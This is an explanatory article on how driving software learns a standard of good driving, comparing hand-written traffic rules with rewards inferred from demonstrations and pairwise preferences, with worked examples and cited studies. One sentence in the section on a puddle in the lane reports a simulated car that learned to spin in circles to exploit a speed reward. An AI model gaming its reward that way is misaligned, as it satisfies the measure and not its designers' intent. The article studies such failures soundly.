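# Learning driving rewards from human preferences versus hand-written traffic rules

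## How a self-driving car is given a standard of good driving

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software does the steering, braking and accelerating. Such cars already carry passengers in several American cities. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) draws on the miles its robotaxis have driven with nobody at the wheel. Waymo is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

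A self-driving car's software has to work out what is around the car and then decide how to move. That decision needs a standard of good driving, because at almost any moment many movements are physically possible and several of them are safe. Engineers can get the standard from people, by recording how they drive or asking which driving they prefer, or they can write it down as traffic rules, formulas and priorities. Most working systems do some of both, so it matters which parts of the system use each standard.

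### From observations to a trajectory

The software's final output is a trajectory, which is the car's planned path over the next few seconds and its speed at each moment. The same curve around a parked van is a different trajectory at 15 km/h than at 50 km/h. The software replaces the trajectory many times a second, so the car never drives one to its end.

In a modular system, separate programs run in sequence, each using the output of the one before. Perception turns sensor data into objects, lanes and traffic lights, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and the planner chooses the trajectory. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys ways of putting traffic law into each of these stages. In one of its examples, perception detects a no-passing zone, and the planner looks up the rule and removes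 overtaking from its list of manoeuvres. The advantage of this design is that an engineer can identify where the rule is applied, but the system is hard to maintain. The industry's early systems had separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and handling traffic lights, an arrangement that Waymo describes as unmaintainable at scale.

An end-to-end model replaces the series of programs with a single network that turns camera images, navigation commands and the car's own state into a trajectory. The function from observation to trajectory (or directly to an action such as braking) is called the policy. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how training usually starts. Developers collect *N* examples, each pairing an observation *o* with the trajectory *y* that an expert driver took. They then adjust the network's parameters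 θ to minimize the average error, (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*y*, π(*o*)), where π(*o*) is the network's own trajectory and *L* measures how far it lies from the expert's. This procedure includes no explicit rule about solid lines, so the car learns how to behave at one from what the experts did in the examples, and engineers can't point to the part of the network that determines this behavior.

Large developers now mix the designs. The network described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) is trained end to end, but it also outputs explicit objects and road elements that other software can check. NVIDIA runs an end-to-end model alongside a separate, safety-certified perception and planning system.

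### Rewards trade, constraints forbid

Software compares trajectories by their features, which are measured properties such as the smallest clearance from another vehicle or the delay caused. A reward is a number, computed from features, that measures how good a piece of driving is, and a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) score a trajectory by adding up the rewards for each step, and a policy by the average score of the trajectories it produces. They also list what the reward would have to cover: progress, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators would weigh these differently.

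Squeezing all this into one number sets a price on everything. Take an invented reward for a car that is stuck behind an obstacle:

*G* = −*d* − 60*c* − 10,000*p*

Here *d* is the expected delay in seconds, *c* is 1 if the car crosses a solid line and 0 if it does not, and *p* is the probability of a collision. Waiting five minutes scores −300. Crossing at once, with a collision risk of one in ten thousand, scores −61, so the car crosses. If a bend hides the oncoming traffic and the risk rises to 3%, crossing scores −360 and the car waits. It also waits if the obstacle will be gone in 40 seconds, because waiting then scores −40. The weight of 60 treats crossing a solid line as equivalent to a one-minute delay, whether or not anyone thought of it that way.

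A hard constraint instead removes trajectories from consideration before their scores are compared. If the constraint is "never cross a solid line", the 60 no longer matters, and neither does whether the delay is five seconds or five hours. This is useful because small conveniences can't add up to justify a violation, but it is also a problem because even a very long delay can't justify one.

Learned standards are often rewards and written standards are often constraints, but not always. Engineers can write a traffic rule as a penalty inside a cost function, as Manas and colleagues note, and the car can then break the rule when other terms outweigh the penalty. Many of the rewards that developers use in training are hand-written formulas.

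### Where the standard enters

During training, the standard shapes the driving policy. Imitating experts is itself a standard, though a crude one. Yang and colleagues point out that two trajectories can be equally far from the expert's while one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason. Developers therefore often refine the imitating network afterwards with rewards or people's preferences, a stage called post-training. If a standard is used only in training, the car doesn't need to compute the reward while driving, because the network keeps the behavior that the reward produced.

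A standard that chooses among candidate trajectories is used in the car as it drives. The system generates a set of candidates, gives each candidate *y* a score *v*(*o*, *y*) based on the current observation *o*, and drives the one with the highest score. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes such a system at Aurora, which builds self-driving trucks. Aurora learns the score from expert drivers by looking for the reward that makes their actual driving most probable. It combines this learned reward with written "invariants", such as not leaving the roadway or, in Aurora's own example, stopping at red lights. Bagnell gives practical reasons for using both. Expert recordings contain few encounters with wrong-way drivers on the interstate, and the experts may have handled those badly. He also says that a system that ran on inflexible rules alone would drive like a robot and be hard for others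 to predict.

A run-time check is applied after the car's software has chosen a trajectory, and it can reject that trajectory but does not search for the best one. Waymo has a separate onboard layer that compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws. The limits are hard, but Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning (training by reward) among its techniques. So even in this check, a written limit may depend on a learned judgement about whether the car is about to breach it.

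Evaluators judge whether driving observed in simulation or recordings was good enough, and their verdict can depend on the standard they choose. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 252 simulated runs in which Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, met a stopped vehicle that partly blocked its lane. The system hit nothing and passed the test. In 168 runs it stopped, nearly always more than five and a half metres short of the vehicle. In the other 84 it drove past without stopping, at its closest leaving a gap of 24 centimetres. A comfort test or a panel of passengers could well have failed the same runs.

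One system may apply a different standard at each of these points. For example, a policy trained on human driving might generate a plan to cross a solid line. The plan ranks highly because it saves time, but the run-time check rejects it because the line is solid. The car then stays where it is and is marked down in the evaluation for blocking the street, even though every part worked as its designers intended.

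The opposite risk is that the standards are too similar. Waymo grades its cars with a model called the Critic, which assesses safety, compliance with traffic law and how the braking feels. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving software would be "grading its own homework". But Waymo also says that the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model, and the Critic also helps with the training. A misjudgement in the shared model could therefore affect all three. Waymo does add human judgement and a separate safety review before it releases anything.

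### A truck in the lane

One example can help compare the methods. A truck has stopped in the lane ahead, and the car can't pass it without crossing a solid line into the oncoming lane, which looks empty for the moment. Should the car wait or cross?

Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, open with a truck unloading furniture beside a continuous line. A car that obeys the rule against crossing the line may be stuck until the unloading is finished. They wrote an exception that lets the car cross if it has stopped behind the truck, the opposite lane is clear and the car's "emotion" is "Nervous". If the emotion is "Relaxed", the car waits. The emotion is only a label for whether the waiting time has run out, and they left the question of how long that time should be to cognitive psychology.

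Their exception shows how much a written rule has to settle. Somebody must define a stopped truck in a way that excludes the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, and must specify how long to wait and how much empty road ahead makes the opposite lane clear. In the 2012 program, "clear" meant free of vehicles, and a companion rule, which sent the car along the sidewalk where there was no second lane, had no such condition. A human reader would know to check for pedestrians too, but software does only what the rule contains. Somebody must also rank the ban on crossing against the duty to keep traffic moving. *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, from the car-parts company Aptiv, uses a double-parked truck and solid lane markings to introduce rulebooks, which are sets of traffic rules in order of priority.

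A learned reward has to account for the same things through its features and training data. Its features must include whether the line is solid, or it will score this manoeuvre the same as ordinary overtaking. Because a trajectory lasts only a few seconds, the reward also needs an estimate of how long the truck will stay; otherwise the measured delay will always be too short to justify crossing. The data must contain enough stopped trucks, with drivers who waited as well as drivers who crossed, to determine the penalty for crossing the line. The penalty learned from these cases must not carry over to other situations, or the car will start to cross solid lines whenever it is running late.

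Both methods also raise the question of why crossing into the oncoming lane is wrong. Two of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed penalise a car for overlapping that lane. Knox and colleagues object to such terms in general because they think a reward should measure outcomes and leave the learner to work out how to achieve them. On that view, a crash is bad and an overlap is only a warning sign. But they also list obedience to the law among the things that a driving reward may have to count, and someone who thinks a car should obey the law for its own sake will want a penalty for crossing the line even on an empty road.

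### Law, habit and approval

"Good driving" can mean driving that is legal, driving that is typical of people, or driving that people approve of. Developers usually convey the law to the software through written rules, typical driving through recordings of drivers, and approval through ratings and comparisons. These standards conflict in the case of the stopped truck.

The law on crossing the center line to pass a stopped delivery truck varies by place. Section 21460 of the California Vehicle Code, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), bars drivers from going to the left of double solid yellow lines. It makes exceptions for certain left turns and U-turns and for lanes that have been reassigned by signs, but not for passing a stopped vehicle. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* also lets drivers cross when signs direct them around a closed or blocked side of the road,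 but there are seldom such signs around a delivery truck. In Britain, *The significance of particular signs in Schedule 9*, part of the regulations on road signs, lets a driver cross the continuous line to pass a stationary vehicle if doing so is safe and necessary. The same paragraph lets drivers cross to pass a cyclist or a horse moving at no more than 10 mph. A programmer can use the 10 mph limit directly but still needs numbers for "safe" and "necessary", which the paragraph doesn't provide.

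Morignot and Nashashibi were confident that drivers cross the line after a reasonable wait and that nobody blames them, but they offered no data and based their model on the driving experience of people in their own laboratory. Waymo has reached a similar view. Its product director, Chris Ludwick, told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that road rules can conflict, since a driver should neither cross a double yellow line nor obstruct traffic. He said a human stuck behind a delivery truck would go around it, and Waymo's cars now do so too. But in an interview on Alabama Public Radio (2025), Bindley said Waymo's position is that it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road and has not set out to make them bend any.

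Approval is harder to define. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving and showed them a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines and an empty opposite lane. In the interviews, several specialists treated obedience to traffic law as a strict moral baseline. Another saw the law as a guideline that safety or fairness could override, but still wanted automated cars to follow the rules at roundabouts where human drivers routinely ignore them. That position is coherent, but neither imitating local drivers nor following the traffic code would reproduce it.

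People can be stricter with machines than with one another. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes complaints about driverless cars that ran stop signs or, in one case, went around a fire truck and parked in a bus stop. People who complain are not a representative sample of the public, and the passengers and pedestrians Bindley interviewed disagreed. One regular rider was pleased that the cars had become nimble enough to take downtown. One man had just walked past the front of a car in a crosswalk when it began to accelerate, and he preferred the old, law-abiding version. Cossette Drossler, who grew up in San Francisco, makes rolling stops herself when she thinks it is safe and would rather not sit behind a robotaxi that stops completely on an empty street, but she does not entirely trust the car to judge when the street is empty enough.

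## Learning a reward from how people drive

Rolling stops like Cossette Drossler's are ordinary driving, and recordings of ordinary driving are plentiful. Engineers can use them for imitation, which means training a network to do what the driver did, or for inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what reward would explain the driver's choices and then building a planner to maximize that reward. The second method is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behavior that earns it.

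### Copying and inferring

Imitation learning trains a network to copy expert drivers without modeling why they drive as they do. One version minimizes the distance between the network's trajectory and the expert's. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes another, in which the network π assigns a probability π(*a*|*s*) to each possible action *a* in a situation *s*. Training maximizes the average of log π(*a*|*s*) over the recorded pairs of situation and action, so braking becomes more probable in situations where the experts braked. Imitation produces only a policy, with no reward weights to adjust, so an engineer who wants a gentler car has to find gentler recordings.

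Inverse reinforcement learning usually begins with a list of features, *f*(ξ), for each trajectory ξ, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, *w*·*f*(ξ), and tries to find the weights *w*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this problem ill-posed, because infinitely many rewards could explain the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any driving, since it makes every trajectory equally good.

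Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey proposed a widely used way around this in 2008. (Bagnell is the same researcher who later described Aurora's planner.) Their maximum-entropy model assumes that drivers favor trajectories with a higher reward but don't always choose the best one:

P(ξ | *w*) = exp(*w*·*f*(ξ)) / *Z*(*w*)

Here *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(*w*·*f*(ξ′)) over all trajectories ξ′ the driver could have chosen, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra point of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by about 2.7. This distribution is the most random one that matches the average features of the recorded driving, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages.

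Fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. A program starts with guessed weights, computes the average feature values that the model predicts, and subtracts them from the averages in the recordings. This difference is the gradient of the log-likelihood, so it gives the direction in which to change the weights (*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, 2026). If people leave an average gap of 30 metres and the model predicts 20, the program raises the weight on the gap. The fit is finished when the averages agree. Computing *Z* exactly would mean summing over a car's endless possible trajectories, so driving planners generally use a limited set of candidates instead.

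### Nine drivers in ten roll through

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of drivers roll through a particular stop sign and 10% stop. Rolling saves two seconds. If *a* is the value of one second and *b* is the penalty for the violation, rolling earns 2*a* − *b* and stopping earns zero. According to the model,

P(roll) / P(stop) = exp(2*a* − *b*) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

so 2*a* − *b* = ln 9, or about 2.2. The fitted reward favors rolling by 2.2 points. A planner that always takes the trajectory with the highest reward will therefore roll every time, although one driver in ten stopped.

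The recordings determine only the combination 2*a* − *b*. Many pairs of weights fit them equally well, and these pairs disagree as soon as the car reaches a junction where rolling saves only half a second:

| Value of a second (*a*) | Penalty for the violation (*b*) | Share rolling when it saves 2 s | Share rolling when it saves 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 90% | 63% |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 90% | 31% |
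| 5.0 | 7.8 | 90% | 0.5% |

The first row describes drivers who ignore the law, and the last describes drivers who take it seriously but are in a great hurry. Data from a second junction would help distinguish them. If rolling saved one second there and drivers split evenly, then *a* − *b* = 0, and the two equations together give *a* = *b* = 2.2. This works only if the junctions don't differ in other ways that matter to drivers, such as the view or the chance of meeting a police car.

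A fitting program will still return a single answer from the first junction alone. If it starts with both weights at zero, the model predicts that half the drivers roll. The recorded drivers save more time and commit more violations than the model predicts, so the program raises both weights. It ends at a reward of about 0.9 for each second saved and a *bonus* of about 0.4 for the violation. A designer can rule out such bonuses. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, allowed no negative weights when they fitted a cost for small single-seat vehicles. A similar restriction at the stop sign would produce the first row of the table, where the penalty is zero.

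So the method learns to break the law from the recorded drivers, and more recordings of the same junction only make its estimate more certain. Imitation has the same problem. Regulators do object to rolling stops, which led to a recall of Tesla's software in 2022. An engineer who wants the car to stop has to set *b* by hand, add a constraint or use only recordings of drivers who stopped.

### Las Vegas

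In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues at Motional, a self-driving car company, describe DriveIRL, the first planner to use the method on a car in dense city traffic. A hand-written generator first proposes 50 to 150 trajectories along the car's route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter then simulates the car following each one for a second and braking firmly, while the other vehicles brake hard. It discards any trajectory that would bring the car within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead. The learned reward scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

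The reward is a small neural network with about 88,700 adjustable parameters. Its features are the time to a predicted collision, the gap and relative speed to the vehicle ahead, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), sideways acceleration, continuity with the past second of driving, and how well the trajectory keeps to the speed limit. Phan-Minh and colleagues gathered about 556 hours of skilled human driving in Las Vegas, trained the network on three-fifths of it and kept the rest for validation and testing. They removed lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to follow other vehicles well. As a result, none of DriveIRL's candidate trajectories goes around the truck stopped in the lane.

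A human's actual trajectory is never exactly among the candidates, so the training treats the closest candidate as the human's choice. Phan-Minh and colleagues first discarded candidates that might be unsafe. When they skipped this step, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1% to 3.6%. Much of the learned reward's safety therefore came from a hand-written check on its training examples.

On 3,000 simulated test scenes, the learned reward had a collision rate of 0.3% without the filter and 0.1% with it. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car in front, had a rate of 0.5%. The learned planner also stayed about twice as close to the human's driving, but the formula scored better on comfort. In tests on the Las Vegas Strip without the filter, DriveIRL drove 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behavior. With the filter,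 it drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the test rules required it, for example at construction zones. These tests covered fewer than 20 miles, which is enough to show that the method can work in heavy traffic but far too little to estimate a crash rate.

Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed DriveIRL's successor, *TreeIRL*, also at Motional. They had noticed that most of DriveIRL's candidates braked or accelerated too much for the situation. Sometimes every candidate was unsuitable, so even a perfect reward could not have led to a good choice. TreeIRL finds its candidates by tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. The team reports more than 500 miles of automated driving around Las Vegas and the best overall performance among the planners they compared.

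TreeIRL's search needs a separate reward, which Tomov and colleagues wrote by hand, with a weight of 10 on collisions and 0.05 on jerk. This hand-written reward largely determines whether the car slows down. The learned reward, trained on 1,360 hours of human driving, determines how gently it does so, which is a much smaller role than defining good driving as a whole. TreeIRL also controls only the car's speed along its lane, so it could not steer around the stopped truck either.

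### Fitted weights in new conditions

Phan-Minh and colleagues trained and tested DriveIRL in the same city. This matters because, as the stop-sign table shows, weights that agree perfectly in familiar conditions can disagree elsewhere. Knox and colleagues add that values and driving culture may differ substantially between regions, and suggest that an ideal design might need many reward functions or one that takes the local context as an input.

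Morales and Ferreri had a similar problem indoors. They recorded ten pairs of people driving side by side along office corridors while they talked. The drivers were nearly always at cruising speed, but a planner also has to start from rest and slow down for obstacles. Weights fitted only to cruising would not penalise standing still, so Morales and Ferreri took a quarter of their training samples from moments when a vehicle was moving at less than 0.6 metres per second. This worked because they knew which situations were missing, which is harder to know on public roads.

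The simulated vehicles also varied their driving less than the people had. In a clear corridor, they kept a good formation for conversation 81% of the time in one direction and 92% in the other, compared with 53% and 56% for the human pairs. The people had switched between two formations, while the planner kept to one. This may well be an improvement for two people who want to talk, but the same effect turns a 90% rate of rolling stops into 100%.

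*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) still lists safety, interpretability and generalization as persistent problems for inverse reinforcement learning in end-to-end driving.

### Small errors and rare events

Another weakness of imitation is compounding error. Good drivers keep near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover from a drift. If a network trained on these recordings lets the car drift a little to one side, the situation is slightly unlike its training data, so its next action is likely to be slightly worse and the drift grows.

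More data of the same kind does not solve this. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples were not enough for plain copying. They altered the experts' recorded driving to create artificial situations in which the car collided or left the road, and added penalties for those outcomes. Yang and colleagues describe a different remedy, in which the partly trained policy drives in simulation while a stronger "teacher" planner supplies the right action for each situation the policy gets into. DriveIRL is less exposed to drift because its generator always steers back towards the lane center, but it too did better when its designers randomly shifted the car's starting position during training.

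Near-crashes are also rare in recordings. Lu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, tackled both problems by combining imitation with a reward. Their training maximized

expected total reward + λ × average log π(*a*|*s*)

where λ sets the strength of the imitation. The reward had only two terms, one penalizing the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle and the other for coming within a metre of the road's edge. Human driving supplied everything else. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, and a separate model picked out the scenes most likely to end in a collision or near-miss. A failure was any collision or departure from the road. These are the results after training on the most difficult tenth of the scenes:

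| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation trained in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combination had 38% fewer failures on the hardest scenes than the better of the two imitators. Across all scenes it had no such advantage, and it covered less distance. The other vehicles in the simulation replayed their recorded movements without reacting, so some crashes happened because a recorded car drove into the policy's car.

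The reward did not include traffic law. Lu and colleagues relied on imitation to teach it, and they attribute a small number of failures to this. If the car ran a red light without hitting anything, that would not have counted as a failure.

Recent work on post-training has turned to the choice of reward. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared several rewards on the same imitation-trained planner. A reward that scored only the planned trajectory gave the best results in open-loop tests, where the plan is not executed, but a success rate of only 78.1% when the planner drove in simulation. That reward was almost insensitive to speed errors. Making the first part of a human trajectory one metre per second faster changed its score by less than 0.001 on average. A reward based on what happened when the simulator executed the plan raised the success rate to 94.4%. Adding a term that kept the car's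 motion close to human driving raised it to 95.2%, so imitation is still useful here, but mainly to keep the policy close to human driving while a reward improves it.

### A puddle in the lane

The main argument for learning from people is that driving involves many trade-offs that nobody has written down. Hand-written rewards can also go badly wrong. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) mention a simulated car that learned to spin in circles because its reward encouraged high speed on a highway.

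In a talk transcribed in *Ashok Elluswamy* (2026), the head of Tesla's AI team argues that software can't decide some driving cases with independent rules and has to consider the whole scene. One rule might tell a car to keep out of the oncoming lane, and another might tell it to avoid puddles. These rules conflict when a puddle fills the car's own lane, and Elluswamy calls the choice a "tiny trolley problem". The answer depends on whether a car is coming and on how much of the oncoming lane is visible, since it may look empty when it isn't. His other example is a group of chickens at the roadside. The way their legs move shows whether they mean to cross, but he doubts that anyone should write code specifically to detect that movement.

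According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Elluswamy said that Tesla once preferred separate modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". In a post that Teslarati quotes, he wrote that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value".

The puddle example is a stronger argument against a list of separate prohibitions than against written standards in general. A written formula that weighs discomfort against the probability of a collision can handle a blocked view by raising that probability. The hard part is choosing weights that give sensible answers in thousands of different scenes, and recordings of human drivers help most with this.

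Elluswamy's claim about values is harder to accept. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and they interpret this as ranking the passengers' comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. But a deep puddle can hide a pothole, so the car may have been avoiding a hazard. The manoeuvre alone doesn't show which explanation is right, just as behaviour at one stop sign is consistent with many pairs of weights. If most drivers roll through stop signs, a car trained on their driving will learn the habit whether or not those drivers value it.

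Elluswamy estimates that the network receives the equivalent of two billion tokens (small units of data) and has to produce two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. With so much input, he says, it can easily learn coincidences instead of the real reason a driver braked. Tesla addresses this partly through its choice of training data. He says that its fleet could record 500 years of driving a day, most of it dull, so the company looks for interesting scenes, such as those with a school bus or a fire engine. In choosing these scenes, Tesla's engineers judge what matters in driving before the network learns anything from people.

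### The driving people want

Even a perfect copy of someone's driving might not please them as a passenger. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, the students rode as passengers while the simulated car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was their own, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering.

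Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four driving tasks. Overall, the students preferred significantly more defensive driving than their own, as measured by features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at intersections. The effect varied by task and was significant in only two of the four. In one of the other two, several students had driven more cautiously than any of the alternatives, and on average the students preferred more aggressive driving than their own. One student complained that the car left more room than they would have, but that drive was the student's own.

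The students mostly believed they were choosing their own style. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their real style.

The participants were few and young, the simulator did not move, and comparing four styles can't reveal anyone's ideal. Even so, the result undermines the assumption that a recording of someone's driving shows how they want a car to drive them. Basu and colleagues point out that people can easily demonstrate how they drive but may be unable to demonstrate how they want to be driven. They can still watch two drives and say which they prefer. Palan and colleagues use such comparisons to correct a reward that they first estimate from demonstrations.

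## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

To learn a reward from comparisons, a program shows a person two trajectories through the same scene, asks which they prefer, adjusts the reward according to the answer, and picks the next pair. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons because people find it difficult to say how much numerical reward a manoeuvre should get. Waymo collects ratings of trajectories instead.

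### From a choice to a number

The usual model of the choice takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the rewards of two trajectories, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*(A) − *R*(B))))

This is the maximum-entropy model of demonstrations with only two trajectories to choose from. If their rewards are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 99.3% if it is higher by 5. The formula can also be used to infer the difference in reward from people's choices. If they choose A 80% of the time, the odds are four to one, so A's reward must be higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

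Predictions depend only on the difference in reward between the two trajectories, so adding 100 points to both changes nothing. The weights are larger when people choose more consistently. Someone who picks the wider gap 99% of the time gets larger weights than someone who picks it 73% of the time, even if both would trade a metre of clearance for the same amount of progress.

Suppose a car is passing a parked van. In this invented example, trajectory A leaves 1.5 metres of clearance and covers 40 metres of road, while trajectory B leaves 0.5 metres and covers 60. If *c* is the reward for a metre of clearance and *q* the reward for ten metres of progress, then *R*(A) − *R*(B) = *c* − 2*q*. The program starts with three candidate pairs of values for *c* and *q* and no reason to favor any of them. The passenger chooses A.

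| Candidate | *c* | *q* | Predicted chance of choosing A | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 33% | 49% |
| Balanced | 2 | 1 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Hurried | 1 | 1 | 27% | 33% | 18% |

The program multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the actual answer under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one. The average weight on clearance rises from 1.67 to 1.82, and the average weight on progress falls from 0.83 to 0.76. The hurried candidate's probability stays above zero, because a hurried passenger would still choose A about one time in four.

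### Choosing the next pair

Many questions would give the program almost no information. If one trajectory hits the van, all three candidates predict the same answer. Active querying means searching for a pair whose answer will be informative. Sadigh and colleagues look for the pair that removes the most "volume", the amount of belief lost in the multiplication step, before rescaling. They score each pair by whichever of the two answers would remove less. The question about the van removes half the belief either way, while a question that everyone answers the same way 99% of the time would probably remove 1%.

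Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), shows that this amounts to asking the question whose answer is hardest for the program to predict. She also proves that, if people answer as the model assumes and the program makes no numerical errors, this method removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy when it asks three times as many questions. The criterion is flawed because the answer to a comparison between two identical trajectories is also unpredictable, but worthless.

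The test used a simulated road with one other car. The reward had five features: distance from the road's edge, position in the lane, speed, heading and closeness to the other car. A simulated person with hidden weights answered 200 questions, and the learned weights were close to the hidden ones. The method got closer than both a version that did not select questions by how informative they were and one that picked them from a fixed list.

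Sadigh then asked real people ten questions each. They preferred the driving that their learned weights produced to driving from deliberately altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, which she attributes to the features and the simulator. She also started everyone from the same reference weights, and ten answers may be too few to move the estimates far from them.

The person has to wait while the program searches for each question. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) generated ten questions at once. Their program sampled 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance and kept the 200 with the least predictable answers. It then repeatedly found the two most similar questions and deleted the less informative one, until ten remained. On the driving task, this cut the computing time per question from 79.2 seconds to 5.5.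 However, the program can't use the first answer in a batch to improve the second question, so it generally needs more questions overall.

Ten people each answered 150 of these questions about driving, and about 70 questions were enough to produce sensible steering at a fixed speed. Eight of the ten had much the same preferences. Of the other two, one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and one regarded some collisions as near-misses that were acceptable to keep up speed.

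### What the features leave out

All these rewards are weighted sums, which can't represent some preferences. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of a person who prefers both aggressive and timid driving to something in between, because the middle option could cause an accident. If speed is the only feature, the middle option scores halfway between the other two, so no weight can make it the worst. Collecting more answers from the person can't fix this, but an engineer can add a feature for collision risk or use a more flexible function. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a more flexible function, a Gaussian process, which is a statistical method that fits curves without fixing their shape in advance, though the designers still had to choose its input features.

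Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, also used the answers to learn a feature. They kept four hand-written features, for lane position, speed, heading and distance from the other car, and added a small neural network that computed a fifth. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions. The researchers used 70 of each driver's answers to train the network and the other 30 to select the best version, then tested the reward on 75 new pairs. The extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best.

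With only the hand-written features, the best trajectories were almost identical for nearly all the drivers. The added feature made the trajectories differ, and all but one stayed on the road and avoided collisions. The exception was the trajectory for the driver whose training had failed, so a more expressive reward can go wrong in ways that a simple one does not.

The choice of trajectories to compare also mattered. An earlier method, designed to get the most information from each answer, had produced a choice between a car that repeatedly crashed into another and one that left the road and drove backwards. Katz and colleagues instead generated each trajectory by maximizing a plausible reward, which made the options more realistic. Even so, one driver chose so many backward trajectories that the best trajectory under the hand-written features began in reverse.

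Designers in effect write rules when they choose features. In Sadigh's simulator, the speed feature measures the gap between the car's speed and the speed limit, so the designers made the limit the reference point before collecting any comparisons. Katz and colleagues allowed no negative weights, which settled in advance that staying in lane is good. Neither set of features records whether a line is solid, so a car with either reward could not learn to respect solid lines, however many comparisons people answered.

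With a learned feature, the designer makes this decision when choosing the inputs. Katz and colleagues at first gave the network only the distance to the other car, so its output could not depend on whether the driver was ahead or behind. When they added an input that showed whether the gap was growing, they found that one driver preferred being in front.

### Starting from a demonstration

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration shows a whole trajectory, so Palan and colleagues start with demonstrations. In the driving simulator, ten comparisons after one demonstration matched the accuracy that took 30 comparisons without one. Two more demonstrations helped only early on. On a simulated robot arm, where good demonstrations were harder to produce, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one.

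They also tried keeping the demonstration as a third option in each question and asking people to rank all three, so that at least one option was reasonable. This helped most when the demonstration was poor.

The people in those driving tests were simulated. Palan and colleagues had 15 human participants train a real robot arm. The participants preferred the combined method to learning from demonstrations alone, but did not find it easier. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question, and one found it hard to tell what the two trajectories were meant to contrast.

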